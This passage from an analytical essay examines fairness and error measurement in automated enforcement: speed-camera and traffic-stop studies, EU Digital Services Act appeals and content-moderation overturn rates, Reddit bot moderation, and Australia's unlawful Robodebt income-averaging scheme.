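A similar attempt in Scotland backfired. *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters* (MacQueen and Bradford, 2015) reports a trial that randomly divided 20 road policing units into two groups during a Christmas safety campaign. Officers in one group had a list of points to cover with every driver and a leaflet to hand out. The drivers they stopped had less trust in the officers and were less satisfied with the stop than drivers in the other areas. The trial found no significant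 effect on how legitimate drivers considered the police.

Ratings fell only relative to the areas without the new approach, where they improved during the campaign. They did not improve in the areas with it, and the difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Only 816 of 12,431 drivers (6.6 per cent) returned the questionnaire. Scottish officers already talked to drivers and explained the stops, and at least 80 per cent of drivers gave positive answers on each question, which left little room for improvement.

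MacQueen and Bradford later interviewed groups of the officers involved and reported in *Where did it all go wrong?* (2016) that many had misunderstood the trial. A merger of Scotland's police forces had already left some feeling unfairly treated, and they resented the trial as another order from above and did not follow all the instructions. They may have taken this resentment out on drivers, though the researchers could not confirm it. The leaflet is less likely to have been the problem. Among drivers who should have received one, 92 per cent of those who remembered it were satisfied with their treatment, compared with 80 per cent of those who did not, though the second group had only 20 drivers.

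A printed letter avoids this problem because its wording is the same however the staff feel about it. But with only a letter, no one answers the driver's questions or notices that the driver is upset, which an experienced officer does without a script.

### Cameras or officers, hidden or visible

Truelove and colleagues also asked 292 Australian drivers to imagine a fine for using a phone, once from a police officer and once from a camera. On scales from 1 to 5, drivers expected the officer to be fairer (4.12 against 3.87) and had more confidence in the officer's decision (3.92 against 3.63). They also expected the officer to listen more and be more respectful and polite.

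Participants saw no difference between the two methods in their opportunity to express their views, which seems to conflict with Wells's finding that drivers missed having a voice. Perhaps they counted the right to go to court as an opportunity to speak, but did not expect anyone in the camera system to listen. They may also have doubted that an officer would let them say much. Only nine of the 292 had ever been fined for using a phone, so most had to imagine the experience. Rating both methods side by side also probably drew attention to the contrast.

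*How visibility and alerts shape speed enforcement legitimacy* (Truelove and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026) compared visible and hidden cameras in a survey of 1,168 Australian drivers. Drivers rated the outcomes of visible cameras as fairer (2.78 against 2.50 on a scale from 1 to 4) and considered visible cameras much more effective (4.50 against 2.86 on a scale from 1 to 7). They may be wrong about effectiveness, because in an earlier trial described in the paper, speeding, crashes and deaths fell after the authorities replaced visible cameras with hidden ones and put up signs warning of them. Choosing cameras by popularity might therefore make roads somewhat less safe.

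The survey also asked whether speed cameras follow fair rules and whether unfair camera decisions can be corrected. Answers to the two questions averaged 2.38 out of 4, just below the midpoint. After the researchers accounted for other beliefs, people who gave higher ratings did not report significantly less speeding. People who thought the speeding law reflected their own values and that obeying it was right did report less.

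This is some evidence against the idea that the Queensland letter worked by making cameras seem fairer. But if fair procedures make people feel more obliged to obey, and that feeling makes them slow down, controlling for the feeling would hide the effect of fairness. Tyler made much the same reply to Gibson about legitimacy and acceptance. Neither a single survey of self-reported speeding nor a trial that recorded only offences can settle the question. A better test would survey people and also record whether they break the rules, as Tyler and colleagues did with users of a social media platform.

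Perceived legitimacy can also affect how many people appeal. Truelove and Oviedo-Trespalacios cite an American study in which drivers contested more speeding tickets after a billboard described the enforcement as a speed trap. The billboard did not make the tickets less accurate, so a rise in disputes may reflect how drivers see a city's cameras more than how often the cameras are wrong.

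## Content moderation: reasons, appeals and reversals on a large scale

Unlike speed cameras, which enforce public law, social media platforms mostly enforce rules they wrote themselves. For years they also largely decided how much to explain and whether to hear an appeal. The European Union now requires them to explain their decisions, hear appeals and publish how often they reverse their decisions. The reversal figures are useful for studying outcome quality if interpreted with some care, but much less useful for judging whether users see the enforcement as legitimate.

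### From removal to outside review

Suppose a museum posts a photograph of a nude statue, and a platform's software mistakes it for pornography. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which the Council of the European Union (2022) adopted with the European Parliament, governs what happens next. The software may find and remove the photograph without any employee looking at it.

Article 17 of the Act requires the platform to give the museum a statement of reasons by the time the removal takes effect. In it, the platform must identify the rule, explain why the photograph breaks it and give the facts behind the decision. The platform must also disclose any use of software to detect the photograph or decide the case, and tell the museum how to contest the result. The statement therefore covers both the standard and the particular decision, the two kinds of explanation that Lee and colleagues distinguish.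 Software may write the statement. The same duty applies when a platform makes a post harder to find, stops payments or suspends an account, but not when it removes deceptive commercial content sent in bulk.

Many users first learn of the rule from the statement itself. Blackwell (2025) notes in *Content Moderation Futures* that people often discover a platform's rules by breaking one, frequently by accident, much like the British driver who received 15 points before learning the speed limit.

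Under Article 20, the museum has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. If the complaint gives sufficient grounds to think the photograph broke no rule, the platform must restore it. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and the platform may not make them by automated means alone. However, the wording doesn't clearly require a person to study every complaint, and it seems to allow an employee to approve answers drafted by software. In the experiment by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, involving a human who usually relied on the algorithm raised perceived fairness much less than involving one who always did a separate analysis.

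Article 21 lets the museum take the dispute to a certified body that is independent of the platform. The museum can apparently do this without complaining to the platform first, because the article covers disputes about the original decision as well as unresolved complaints. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases, and can charge the museum no more than a nominal fee. The platform must take part in good faith, but the body cannot impose a binding settlement. The museum can also go to court at any stage.

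| Step | Must a person take part? | Does it bind the platform? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and removal | No | Not applicable |
| Statement of reasons (Article 17) | No | The platform must send one |
| Internal complaint (Article 20) | Yes, qualified staff must supervise | The platform must reverse a decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds |
| Outside dispute body (Article 21) | The body needs relevant expertise, but the article does not say that a person must decide each case | No, but the platform must engage in good faith |

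People who report a post have the same two routes if the platform leaves it up. This is unusual in enforcement. For example, nobody can appeal when a speed camera fails to catch a speeding driver. Appeals can therefore correct some missed breaches as well as wrongful penalties. None of the steps gives users outcome control, because someone else always decides.

Article 17 also requires reasons precise enough for users to appeal effectively. The legislators evidently expected explanation and appeal to reinforce each other. People's fairness ratings in the loan experiment showed no sign of this, but the two could still reinforce each other in practice. For example, a museum that knows the platform objected to nudity can explain in its appeal that the image shows a marble statue.

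### Nine billion decisions

Platforms reported making more than nine billion moderation decisions in the first half of 2025, most on their own initiative, according to InfoCom's *Δύο χρόνια Πράξη για τις Ψηφιακές Υπηρεσίες* (2026), a Greek news report on official figures. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) adds that 99 per cent of decisions in that period enforced the platforms' own terms, not the law on illegal content.

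Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale*, analysed 439 million statements of reasons from eight very large platforms and found that the platforms had enforced the vast majority of these moderation decisions automatically. The true share may be higher. The uniform processing times at TikTok and X lead HateAid (2025), a campaign group, to suspect that both platforms make many automated decisions without labelling them as such. This evidence is indirect, but if the group is right, some users do not receive part of the explanation they are legally entitled to.

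In the Act's first two years, users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' internal systems, and the platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, or almost 50 million. Users left most decisions uncontested, as 165 million is less than 2 per cent of the number the platforms made in the first half of 2025 alone. Many of the uncontested decisions probably concerned obvious spam, and some users may not have noticed that a platform had made their posts harder to find.

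Overturn rates also vary widely. *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Apple reversed 8 of 370 account terminations on appeal, or about 2 per cent. Apple may have terminated accounts more carefully than other companies remove posts, or its reviewers may have been less willing to admit a mistake, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

How easy it is to complain also affects the figures. On 30 November 2026, the European Commission announced that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had four months to simplify its systems for reporting content and contesting decisions (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that users will reach the reporting tool within two clicks,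 instead of 11 to 20. If contesting a decision also becomes much easier, different people will do it, and Meta's overturn rate may change even if its moderation does not.

### Winning because the platform sent nothing

By September 2026 there were eleven certified dispute bodies, all free to users. In the first half of 2025, such bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The Commission says they overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed.

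Appeals Centre Europe's own figures suggest caution about such percentages. *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026), by the chief executive of the Dublin-based centre, reports that it received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. About half fell within its remit. *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, covers more than 10,000 disputes that the centre decided. The centre could examine the disputed content in just under 3,000 of them, and it disagreed with the platform in 59 per cent of those. In the other 7,000 or so, the user won by default because the platform never sent the content.

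Counting the defaults, users won about 88 per cent of the time (59 per cent of 3,000, or 1,770, plus 7,000 defaults makes 8,770 out of 10,000). The increase from 59 to 88 per cent comes from counting defaults and does not reflect whether the platforms had applied their rules correctly. The Commission did not specify in its announcement whether its 52 per cent includes defaults.

Suspended accounts are the extreme case. The centre received more than 4,600 eligible complaints about Facebook and Instagram accounts, but Meta supplied the necessary content in fewer than 100. Users won about a third of the cases that the centre could examine. Meta might have supplied the content mainly when it had a strong case, so we cannot assume that it would have won the other cases at the same rate, but the defaults are not evidence that it would have lost them.

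Among the cases it examined, the centre thought the platform should have restored 52 per cent of the posts it had removed, and should have removed 63 per cent of the reported posts it had left up. These are again shares of disputes, not of all posts.

A platform can ignore any of these rulings. Hughes says platforms have followed many of the centre's decisions, and that even a non-binding decision makes them reconsider. Hughes has an interest in the system's success, but the claim is plausible, since a platform may prefer restoring a post to defending its removal. Still, a user can win a dispute and remain locked out of the account. None of the survey experiments on loans, hiring or company decisions tested how people judge an appeal they win without getting the result they wanted.

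The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an outside study from November 2026, concludes that the system works and is developing. It also identifies problems with which decisions are eligible, how platforms share information and tell users about the dispute bodies, what the bodies charge, and whether platforms carry out their rulings. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) argue in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* that the fee arrangements reward quantity over quality. Users pay nothing and the platform pays regardless of who wins, so the bodies have a financial reason to take more cases. They raise this as a concern for researchers to investigate and do not show that the bodies' decisions have become worse.

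### Experts, juries and agreement with the decision

The official figures measure what users do, but not whether they consider a platform's authority legitimate. Pan and colleagues asked about this directly in an experiment comparing four ways of deciding whether a Facebook post should stay up: by a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts, or a jury of ordinary users.

The 93 participants, all American Facebook users, each saw four decisions, one from each process. The researchers had picked nine real posts, on subjects such as vaccination and electoral fraud, that an earlier group of participants disagreed about. They assigned the process and the result at random, and told participants only afterwards that the decisions were invented. After each decision, participants answered five questions on a scale from 1 to 5, covering satisfaction with the decision, trust, impartiality, whether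 Facebook should keep using the process, and whether the process should have this authority. The total, from 5 to 25, measured perceived legitimacy.

The expert panel, a group of people with relevant training, scored 1.8 points higher than the algorithm and 1.7 points higher than the jury. Pan and colleagues had expected the jury to do best because it is independent of the company and democratic. The individual contractor scored 0.8 points higher than the algorithm, but this could easily be due to chance (the standard error was 0.6). In written comments, 42 per cent of participants expressed some preference for groups over individual moderators.

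When participants compared the four processes at the end, they separated impartiality from trust.

| Share of participants choosing each process | Most impartial | Least impartial | Most trusted | Least trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | 9% | 46% | 14% | 35% |
| Algorithm | 51% | 13% | 30% | 34% |
| Expert panel | 28% | 8% | 41% | 9% |
| Jury of users | 18% | 36% | 28% | 27% |

Half the participants thought the algorithm was the most impartial, but slightly more people trusted it the least than trusted it the most. Similarly, the drivers in Wells's study found speed cameras consistent but unfair.

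Agreement with the decision mattered more than who had made it. Each additional step of agreement raised the total by about 1.9 points, as much as the gap between the expert panel and the algorithm. Part of this effect is to be expected, because one of the five questions asked whether people were satisfied with the decision. But analysing each question separately gave consistent results, so agreement also affected whether people thought the process should have authority at all.

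Pan and colleagues found that the expert panel's advantage was about the same whether or not participants agreed with the decision, whereas Brockner and Wiesenfeld's research suggests that the process would matter most to people who dislike the result. With only 93 participants, the study can't rule out a moderate difference.

The participants were bystanders, like those who rated Martin and Waldman's scenarios about video takedowns and other company decisions. They received almost no explanation and could not appeal, so the experiment does not test the rights in the DSA. It does suggest that users may respect an outside body of experts more than a platform employee who checks complaints, but the outside bodies handle only a tiny fraction of the disputes. The experiment also suggests a limit to what any procedure can achieve when people disagree about the rule itself, because somebody will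 dislike the outcome either way.

### Bots and volunteers on Reddit

On Reddit, unpaid volunteers do much of the moderating within separate communities called subreddits, with help from software bots. In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit to the platforms that face the DSA's strictest rules (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Subreddits also provide a rare view of what happens when people review content that software has removed.

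In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied five years of public moderation logs from 24 subreddits. The logs contain almost 4.3 million approvals and removals, 44 per cent of them by bots. The researchers called a case disputed if at least two moderators had taken conflicting actions on the same comment. They reported that about one case in seven was disputed.

That figure is a share of actions. Disputed cases accounted for 578,251 actions, or 13.5 per cent. Each disputed case must contain at least two actions, so disagreement, though still common, affected at most about 289,000 of the 3.7 million comments in the logs, or roughly 8 per cent.

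Disputes involving bots accounted for 46 per cent of the disputed actions. When a bot acted first, it removed the comment 95 per cent of the time. In 93 per cent of the disputes that began with a bot and ended with a human, a human approved the comment directly after the bot removed it. Alipour and colleagues call this overmoderation by bots.

The pattern looks less dramatic when compared with the total number of actions bots took. By definition, a dispute that starts with a removal must include an approval. Because a dispute takes at least two actions, the roughly 267,000 actions in disputes involving bots concerned at most about 133,000 comments, while bots took about 1.9 million actions altogether. If bots usually acted once on each comment, humans reversed at most about 7 per cent of bot actions. The logs don't record how many removals a human examined and left in place, or how many no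 one examined, so this figure is not the bots' error rate.

Disputes were relatively common over trolling, coordinated invasions from other communities and the publication of private information, while undisputed cases more often concerned spam or formatting. A word filter can recognise a forbidden link, but recognising trolling requires a moderator to judge what the writer meant. The sample ends in November 2022, so most of its bots were presumably simple filters of this kind, and modern language models might make different mistakes. Alipour and colleagues found that the language models they tested matched the final decision less often in disputed cases. Human moderators had also disagreed on these cases, however, so a mismatch does not necessarily mean the model was wrong.

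The study treated the last action in each case as the correct one. This has some support, because in disputes between two human moderators, the one who reversed the decision had served 51 days longer on average. Experience may bring better judgement, but it may also bring the authority to have the last word. The sample is also unusual, since the communities volunteered to publish their logs and most discuss politics or other controversial subjects.

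None of the actions in these logs depends on a user's appeal. Moderators can correct a bot on their own initiative, which helps people who would never have complained. However, only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments had an interpretable reason attached to any action.

### What an overturn rate leaves out

As with the bus-lane fines, a platform's overturn rate is not its error rate, and a larger invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, 5,000 of them wrongly. Users appeal 10 per cent of the wrongful removals, which makes 500 appeals. They also appeal 2 per cent of the other 95,000 removals, perhaps because they hope for leniency or disagree with the rule. That adds 1,900 appeals, for a total of 2,400.

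Reviewers reverse 80 per cent of the wrongful removals that reach them and mistakenly reverse 5 per cent of the correct ones. They therefore restore 400 posts that broke no rule and 95 that did. The overturn rate is 495 out of 2,400, or about 21 per cent.

The true error rate of the removals was 5 per cent. Reading the overturn rate as an error rate therefore makes the platform look four times worse than it is. Dividing the reversals by all 100,000 removals gives 0.5 per cent, which makes it look ten times better.

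The appeals corrected 400 of the 5,000 wrongful removals, or 8 per cent. Another 100 users appealed against a wrongful removal and lost, and 4,500 never appealed. Because the reviewers also restored 95 posts that should have stayed down, total mistakes fell only from 5,000 to 4,695.

Different appeal systems could change these numbers in surprising ways. Each row below starts with the same 5,000 wrongful removals.

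| Appeal system | Appeals | Overturn rate | Wrongful removals corrected | Mistakes remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2,400 | 21% | 400 | 4,695 |
| Easier appeals: 40% of wronged users and 20% of the others appeal | 21,000 | 12% | 1,600 | 4,350 |
| Lenient reviewers: they reverse 90% of wrongful removals and 30% of correct ones | 2,400 | 43% | 450 | 5,120 |
| Clearer reasons: 20% of wronged users and 1% of the others appeal | 1,950 | 43% | 800 | 4,248 |

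When appeals become easier, the platform corrects four times as many wrongful removals, but the overturn rate nearly halves because there are almost nine times as many appeals. The extra work may tempt the platform to automate more of the reviews.

The last two systems have the same overturn rate but opposite effects on the number of mistakes. Lenient reviewers restore so many posts that broke the rules that the platform ends up with more mistakes than if it had heard no appeals. Clearer reasons reduce mistakes more than any other change in the table. In that scenario, users who broke a rule recognise it and give up, while wronged users see the error and object. Explanation and appeal would then reinforce each other in improving outcomes. But the numbers are invented, and an official-sounding explanation might just as easily discourage users who are in the right.

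The table also gives every mistake equal weight. Someone who thinks removing an innocent user's post is far worse than leaving up a forbidden one might still prefer the lenient reviewers, who leave slightly fewer wrongful removals in place than in the original example. For threats of violence, most people would probably weigh the two mistakes differently.

### Why reversals set a minimum

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, shows that a platform can use its reversals to set a lower bound on the number of wrongful removals, even if it knows nothing about the users who didn't appeal. If every reversal is an admission that a removal was wrong, there must be at least as many wrongful removals as reversals. Any wrongful removals that users didn't appeal can only make the true number higher.

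To estimate the error rate of all removals from the appeals, the platform would have to know how users who appeal differ from those who do not. In the original example, users whose content was wrongly removed were five times as likely to appeal as the others, but a real platform could learn that ratio only by checking removals that nobody had contested.

The lower bound avoids this problem, but it depends on other assumptions:

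- Every reversal concerns one of the removals in the count. A platform that divides March's reversals by March's removals breaks this condition, because some of those reversals concern posts it removed in February.
- No removal counts twice.
- The reviewer considers the same evidence, under the same rule and the same standard, as the original decision-maker.
- Each reversal is right, judged by the platform's own rules.

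The last assumption fails in the invented example, because 95 of the 495 reversals were mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues allow for this by discounting the reversals. If *R* is the number of reversals and ε is the share that are not genuine admissions of error, there are at least (1 − ε) × *R* wrongful removals. Here ε is 95/495, or about 19 per cent, so the lower bound falls from 495 to 400, which is correct but far below 5,000.

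The assumption about evidence fits awkwardly with giving users a voice. If a reviewer restores the photograph because the museum sends a document the platform had never seen, the first decision may have been reasonable given what the platform knew. Agarwal and colleagues treat this as a new decision that should not count towards the bound. But the DSA requires platforms to reverse a decision when a complaint contains information showing that the user's conduct did not warrant it. Some legally required reversals therefore don't measure how accurate the software was on the evidence it had.

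A lower bound on the error rate is most useful when a platform has promised a certain accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues imagine a platform that removes a million posts, aims to be wrong about no more than 3 per cent of them, and reverses 47,000 removals. If every reversal corrected a real mistake, at least 4.7 per cent of the removals were wrong and the platform missed its target. This would hold even if up to 36 per cent of the reversals were unwarranted, because the remaining 64 per cent would still slightly exceed the 30,000 mistakes the target allows.

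The platform would know it had missed the target once it had made 30,000 genuine reversals, without waiting for the remaining appeals, because later reversals can only raise the total.

A platform that passes the test may still be inaccurate. In the earlier example, 5 per cent of removals were wrong but only 0.5 per cent were reversed, so the platform would easily pass with the same target of 3 per cent. A platform could also pass by rejecting more appeals, which would leave its users worse off. And if the software and the reviewers misread a rule in the same way, the reviewers will uphold wrongful removals and the bound will stay low.

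An audit can estimate the number of wrongful removals by having experts check a random sample of all removals, including those nobody contested. Agarwal and colleagues show that checking whether a platform's reversals exceed the audit's upper limit for errors would add almost no information about moderation quality. Correct reversals can never outnumber actual errors, so they can exceed the upper limit only if that limit is too low. If the limit is too low 2.5 per cent of the time, correct reversals will exceed it at most 2.5 per cent of the time, however bad the moderation. When a platform's reversals do exceed the limit, the audit or the records are probably at fault.

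User reports give a similar bound on missed breaches. If a platform removes a million posts and later confirms that it wrongly left up another 140,000, it cannot have caught more than about 88 per cent of the forbidden posts (1,000,000 out of 1,140,000). This holds only if the million includes every forbidden post the platform removed by any method. If the count omits another team's removals, the true share could be higher than 88 per cent.

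The DSA requires platforms to publish indicators of their automated systems' accuracy. Under later rules, these include precision (the share of removals that were right) and recall (the share of forbidden posts that the platform caught), and platforms must also explain their method. But the rules don't define accuracy itself, so a platform could count every decision that nobody overturned as accurate. In the original example, it would then report 99.5 per cent accuracy when the true figure was 95 per cent, and it could raise the reported figure by granting fewer appeals.

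The rules do not require platforms to publish a target in advance either, so outsiders usually have nothing to compare the reversals with. Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms publish one, but acknowledge that a sensible company would then choose a target it could easily meet. They would therefore require the published target to be the one the company uses internally, though a regulator would need access to the company's records to check that the two match.

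## Robodebt: appeals that succeeded while the rule stayed in force

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian government scheme that used software to claim back welfare payments. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people without a proper legal basis. The method of calculating debts was itself unlawful, whereas a platform's rule against pornography may still be sound when the platform restores a photograph of a statue. Members of an appeals tribunal began to question the debt calculation method in 2016, but the government corrected only the debts of people who appealed and kept using the method on everyone else.

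Much of the evidence comes from a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). The overview of its report, reprinted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), calls the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

### How averaging created debts

Australian law based each fortnight's benefit on what the person earned in that fortnight, so that people got help when they had little or no income. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the benefits agency. The tax office had only what employers reported, which could be a single total for the whole year.

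The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had compared these records for years. It used to pick about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year, and an officer would check each file, contact the person and, if necessary, ask the employer for exact figures. Under Robodebt, the department planned about 867,000 reviews covering three past years, with as little staff work as possible. If a recipient did not explain a difference between the records, the department used income averaging, which meant dividing the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given.

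Suppose a person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit and correctly reports no earnings. If the employer has given the whole year as the period of work, averaging spreads the A$26,000 across all 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. The person then appears to have failed to report A$13,000 of earnings while on benefit.

Under a simplified rule, the full payment might be A$500 a fortnight, falling by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. With no earnings, the person was entitled to the full A$500. Imaginary earnings of A$1,000 would reduce the calculated entitlement to A$50. The department would then claim back A$450 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850, and could add a 10 per cent penalty, even though the person owed nothing.

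Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, or whose employer reports the exact dates of a steady job, but many people on benefits have irregular work. Students were especially exposed to errors because, as The Conversation points out, the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

Deanna Amato's court case helped to end the scheme. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), she earned A$24,811 from a café in the 2011–12 tax year and began full-time study in February 2012. The department averaged her wages over the whole year, at about A$950 a fortnight, including the months when she received student benefit. It claimed that she owed A$2,754. It later checked with her employer and bank and found that it had overpaid her by A$1.48, according to Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her.

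### What the department explained

In its first letter, the department told people that the tax office's figures differed from their own and that they had to confirm or update the information. It warned that if they did not, it would use the tax office's figures, which might result in a debt. It left out the responsible team's phone number to make people respond online.

The department did not explain averaging. The person in the example above, asked whether they had earned A$26,000 that year, could truthfully say yes without any warning that the department would use the answer to calculate a debt. The debt notices did not show how the department had reached the figure either, so people could not see that it had assumed a steady wage.

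The notices mentioned a right to a review. But to use it, people needed to understand what had happened, and the Commission found that virtually impossible to work out from the department's documents. The loan experiment found no sign that explanations and appeals reinforce each other, but its participants never had to prepare an appeal.

Many people never saw the letters. The department wrote to former recipients at their last known addresses, but some had left the benefit system years earlier. It sent eight letters to a house where Amato no longer lived, and she learned of the debt only after the department had taken her tax refund of A$1,709.87.

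The department had reason to expect inaccurate debts. In its 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. The Royal Commission concluded from those results that 60 per cent of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate (Self Employed Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*). By late January 2017, 99,404 recipients, or 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

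### Who had to prove what

Robodebt required recipients to show that they did not owe a debt, whereas previously the department had to gather evidence that they did. This nominally gave recipients a voice before the decision and considerable process control, but supplying the evidence was a burden. The department asked about earnings from as long as five years before, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some recipients were embarrassed to tell a former employer that they had claimed benefits.

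Victoria Legal Aid argued that a person's failure to reply cannot make an inaccurate calculation correct. The department could not tell from a missing reply which fortnights someone had worked or, in Amato's case, even whether she had received the letter.

Adding a human did not solve this problem. The agreed facts in Amato's case describe a later version of the process, from 2017, as "partly automated". If a person did not reply within 28 days, a compliance officer calculated a provisional debt by averaging, searched the person's records for an explanation and tried twice to phone them. If that failed, the officer had to treat the averaged figure as accurate enough.

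The officer in Amato's case left a second message at 10.49 one morning and applied the averaged income at 11.42. Under the department's instructions, officers could not rely on the earnings a person had reported at the time unless they could verify them in conversation. An officer might notice that the department had already claimed the same debt, but could not reject averaging. Survey participants had valued a human who does a separate analysis, but the department had instructed these officers to apply the rule that made the debts wrong.

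Recipients had almost no outcome control. They had 28 days to arrange repayment before the department began withholding part of their benefits. It could also take money from tax refunds and bank accounts, mostly through notices that software issued automatically, and could stop some debtors from leaving the country. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 people. That total is weak evidence of whether they accepted the debts, because the department took some of the money without their agreement, and the Commission had no doubt that others paid because they could not prove they owed nothing.

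### Why winning an appeal changed so little

People could take their case to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was independent of the department. Its first tier heard cases in private, usually with only the applicant present, and did not publish its decisions. Either side could then ask for a new hearing at the second tier, which usually published its own decisions.

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the first tier, set aside a debt based on averaging. Kyrou (2024) describes the case in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*. Before the hearing, Carney asked the department to answer several questions of law and invited it to attend. The department did not attend. Its written submissions left two of the questions unanswered and did not consider whether averaging was lawful.

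Carney held that an average could not establish what someone had earned in a particular fortnight, so it could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law. This reasoning did not depend on the applicant's circumstances, so it applied to every debt based on averaging alone.

Between 2016 and 2022, the first tier questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in the circumstances in about 114. Averaging therefore failed in 79 per cent of these decisions, but there was only about one decision against averaging for every 1,000 people with an unlawful debt. As with the platforms, appeals could succeed at a high rate while a huge number of mistakes went uncorrected.

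After each loss, the department did what the tribunal had ordered in that case, such as obtaining better evidence, and otherwise ignored the ruling. It justified this by pointing out, correctly, that not every tribunal member rejected averaging. First-tier decisions also did not bind the members who heard later cases. But the department never appealed to the second tier, which could have given a more authoritative answer.

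Publicity was one reason the department did not challenge the rulings. In May 2018, an official advised against challenging one because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. Carney (2023) accuses the government of having "gamed" the tribunal in this way. The department also did not tell new applicants, or the members hearing their cases, about the earlier rulings, so each applicant had to find the flaw in averaging again.

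Inattention also played a part. The law required the head of the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, to take account of relevant tribunal decisions, but nobody passed them on. According to The New Daily (2023), the manager of the 400-person appeals branch told the Commission that her staff could not read all of the tribunal's 13,000 decisions a year. She had not read a key ruling on averaging. Picking out only the decisions that raised a legal problem would have taken much less work.

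Losing appeals also cost the department little. The average unlawful debt was about A$4,070. If all 431 adverse decisions had concerned debts of that size and the department had cancelled every debt, it would have given up less than A$1.8 million, or about a thousandth of what it was claiming. Losses on that scale would have given officials no financial reason to change the method.

### The defence of averaging

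Ministers' 2015 proposal to Cabinet stated that the new approach would not change how the department assessed income. In early 2017, after newspapers had reported many wrong debts, ministers again maintained that the system had not changed. The Commission found this claim false. The department had used averages before, but only in limited circumstances and often after the recipient had agreed that the figure was right.

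A more serious defence was that the department used averaging only as a last resort. An in-house lawyer advised in 2017 that it could do so if a person had been given the chance to provide information and had not taken it. This defence has some merit, because an agency cannot let people keep overpayments simply by ignoring its letters, and Kyrou accepts that averaging could be lawful as a last resort in very rare circumstances. But the lawyer cited no statute or case, and averaging was used in 76 per cent of the early online cases, too many for it to have been a last resort. The department could also have asked employers and banks first, and when it finally did this for Amato, the debt almost disappeared.

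Ministers also relied on an April 2017 report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The Ombudsman was satisfied that the system produced accurate debts "based on the available information". That was weak reassurance, because that information did not show when people had earned their money. The Commission also found that officials had deceived the Ombudsman. They had legal advice from 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. When the Ombudsman pressed for this advice, they claimed the department had since dealt with the problem by letting people correct the tax office's figures, although the plan had always included that opportunity.

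Even after the Commission reported, former ministers maintained that the government had stopped the scheme when it learned of the problems. The Australian Government's response calls this demonstrably false and adds that the department targeted most of the people affected by the scheme after early 2017. The response came from the former ministers' political opponents, but the dates support it. Newspapers were widely reporting wrong debts by January 2017, and the department kept averaging incomes for almost three more years.

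### How the government stopped

The courts succeeded where the tribunal had not, although the department tried the same tactic in court. In early 2019, a recipient named Masterton challenged averaging in the Federal Court. The government's lawyers advised that averaging could not prove this debt. The department then used other evidence to reduce the debt to zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule.

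It also cancelled almost all of Amato's debt after she sued. According to Carney, her case continued only because the government refused to pay A$92 in interest on the money it had taken. Meanwhile, Masterton's case had led to a request for an opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. In September 2019 he advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person's earnings had been steady.

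On 19 November 2019, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on income averaging alone. Eight days later, with the government's consent, the Federal Court declared Amato's debt invalid. Information Age reports that the court held there had been no material capable of supporting the conclusion that she owed anything.

Lawyers started a class action on the day of the announcement, and the department could not end it by cancelling one person's debt. In 2020 the government promised to refund everything it had collected through averaging and cancel the rest. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the Federal Court approved a further A$112 million, including legal costs. About 394,000 people were to share it, mainly as interest on money the government had wrongly held.

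The judge saw little evidence at that stage that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The Commission then uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. Two recipients tried to reopen the settlement, alleging that officials had known of the illegality or had been recklessly indifferent to it.

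This led to a new settlement of up to A$548.5 million, which the court approved on 23 June 2026. In the judgment, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) considers the allegation especially strong for the period from 2017 to the end of the scheme, but the court never decided it because the case ended without a trial.

Up to A$475 million of the new money is for compensation. People who made repayments can take A$1,750 without evidence. Most others with an averaged debt can receive A$1,000 if they show it harmed them. Either group can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may bring much more but requires proof of losses. Some bereaved relatives can also claim, because people died by suicide after the government pursued them. The administrators expect to finish the payments by July 2028.

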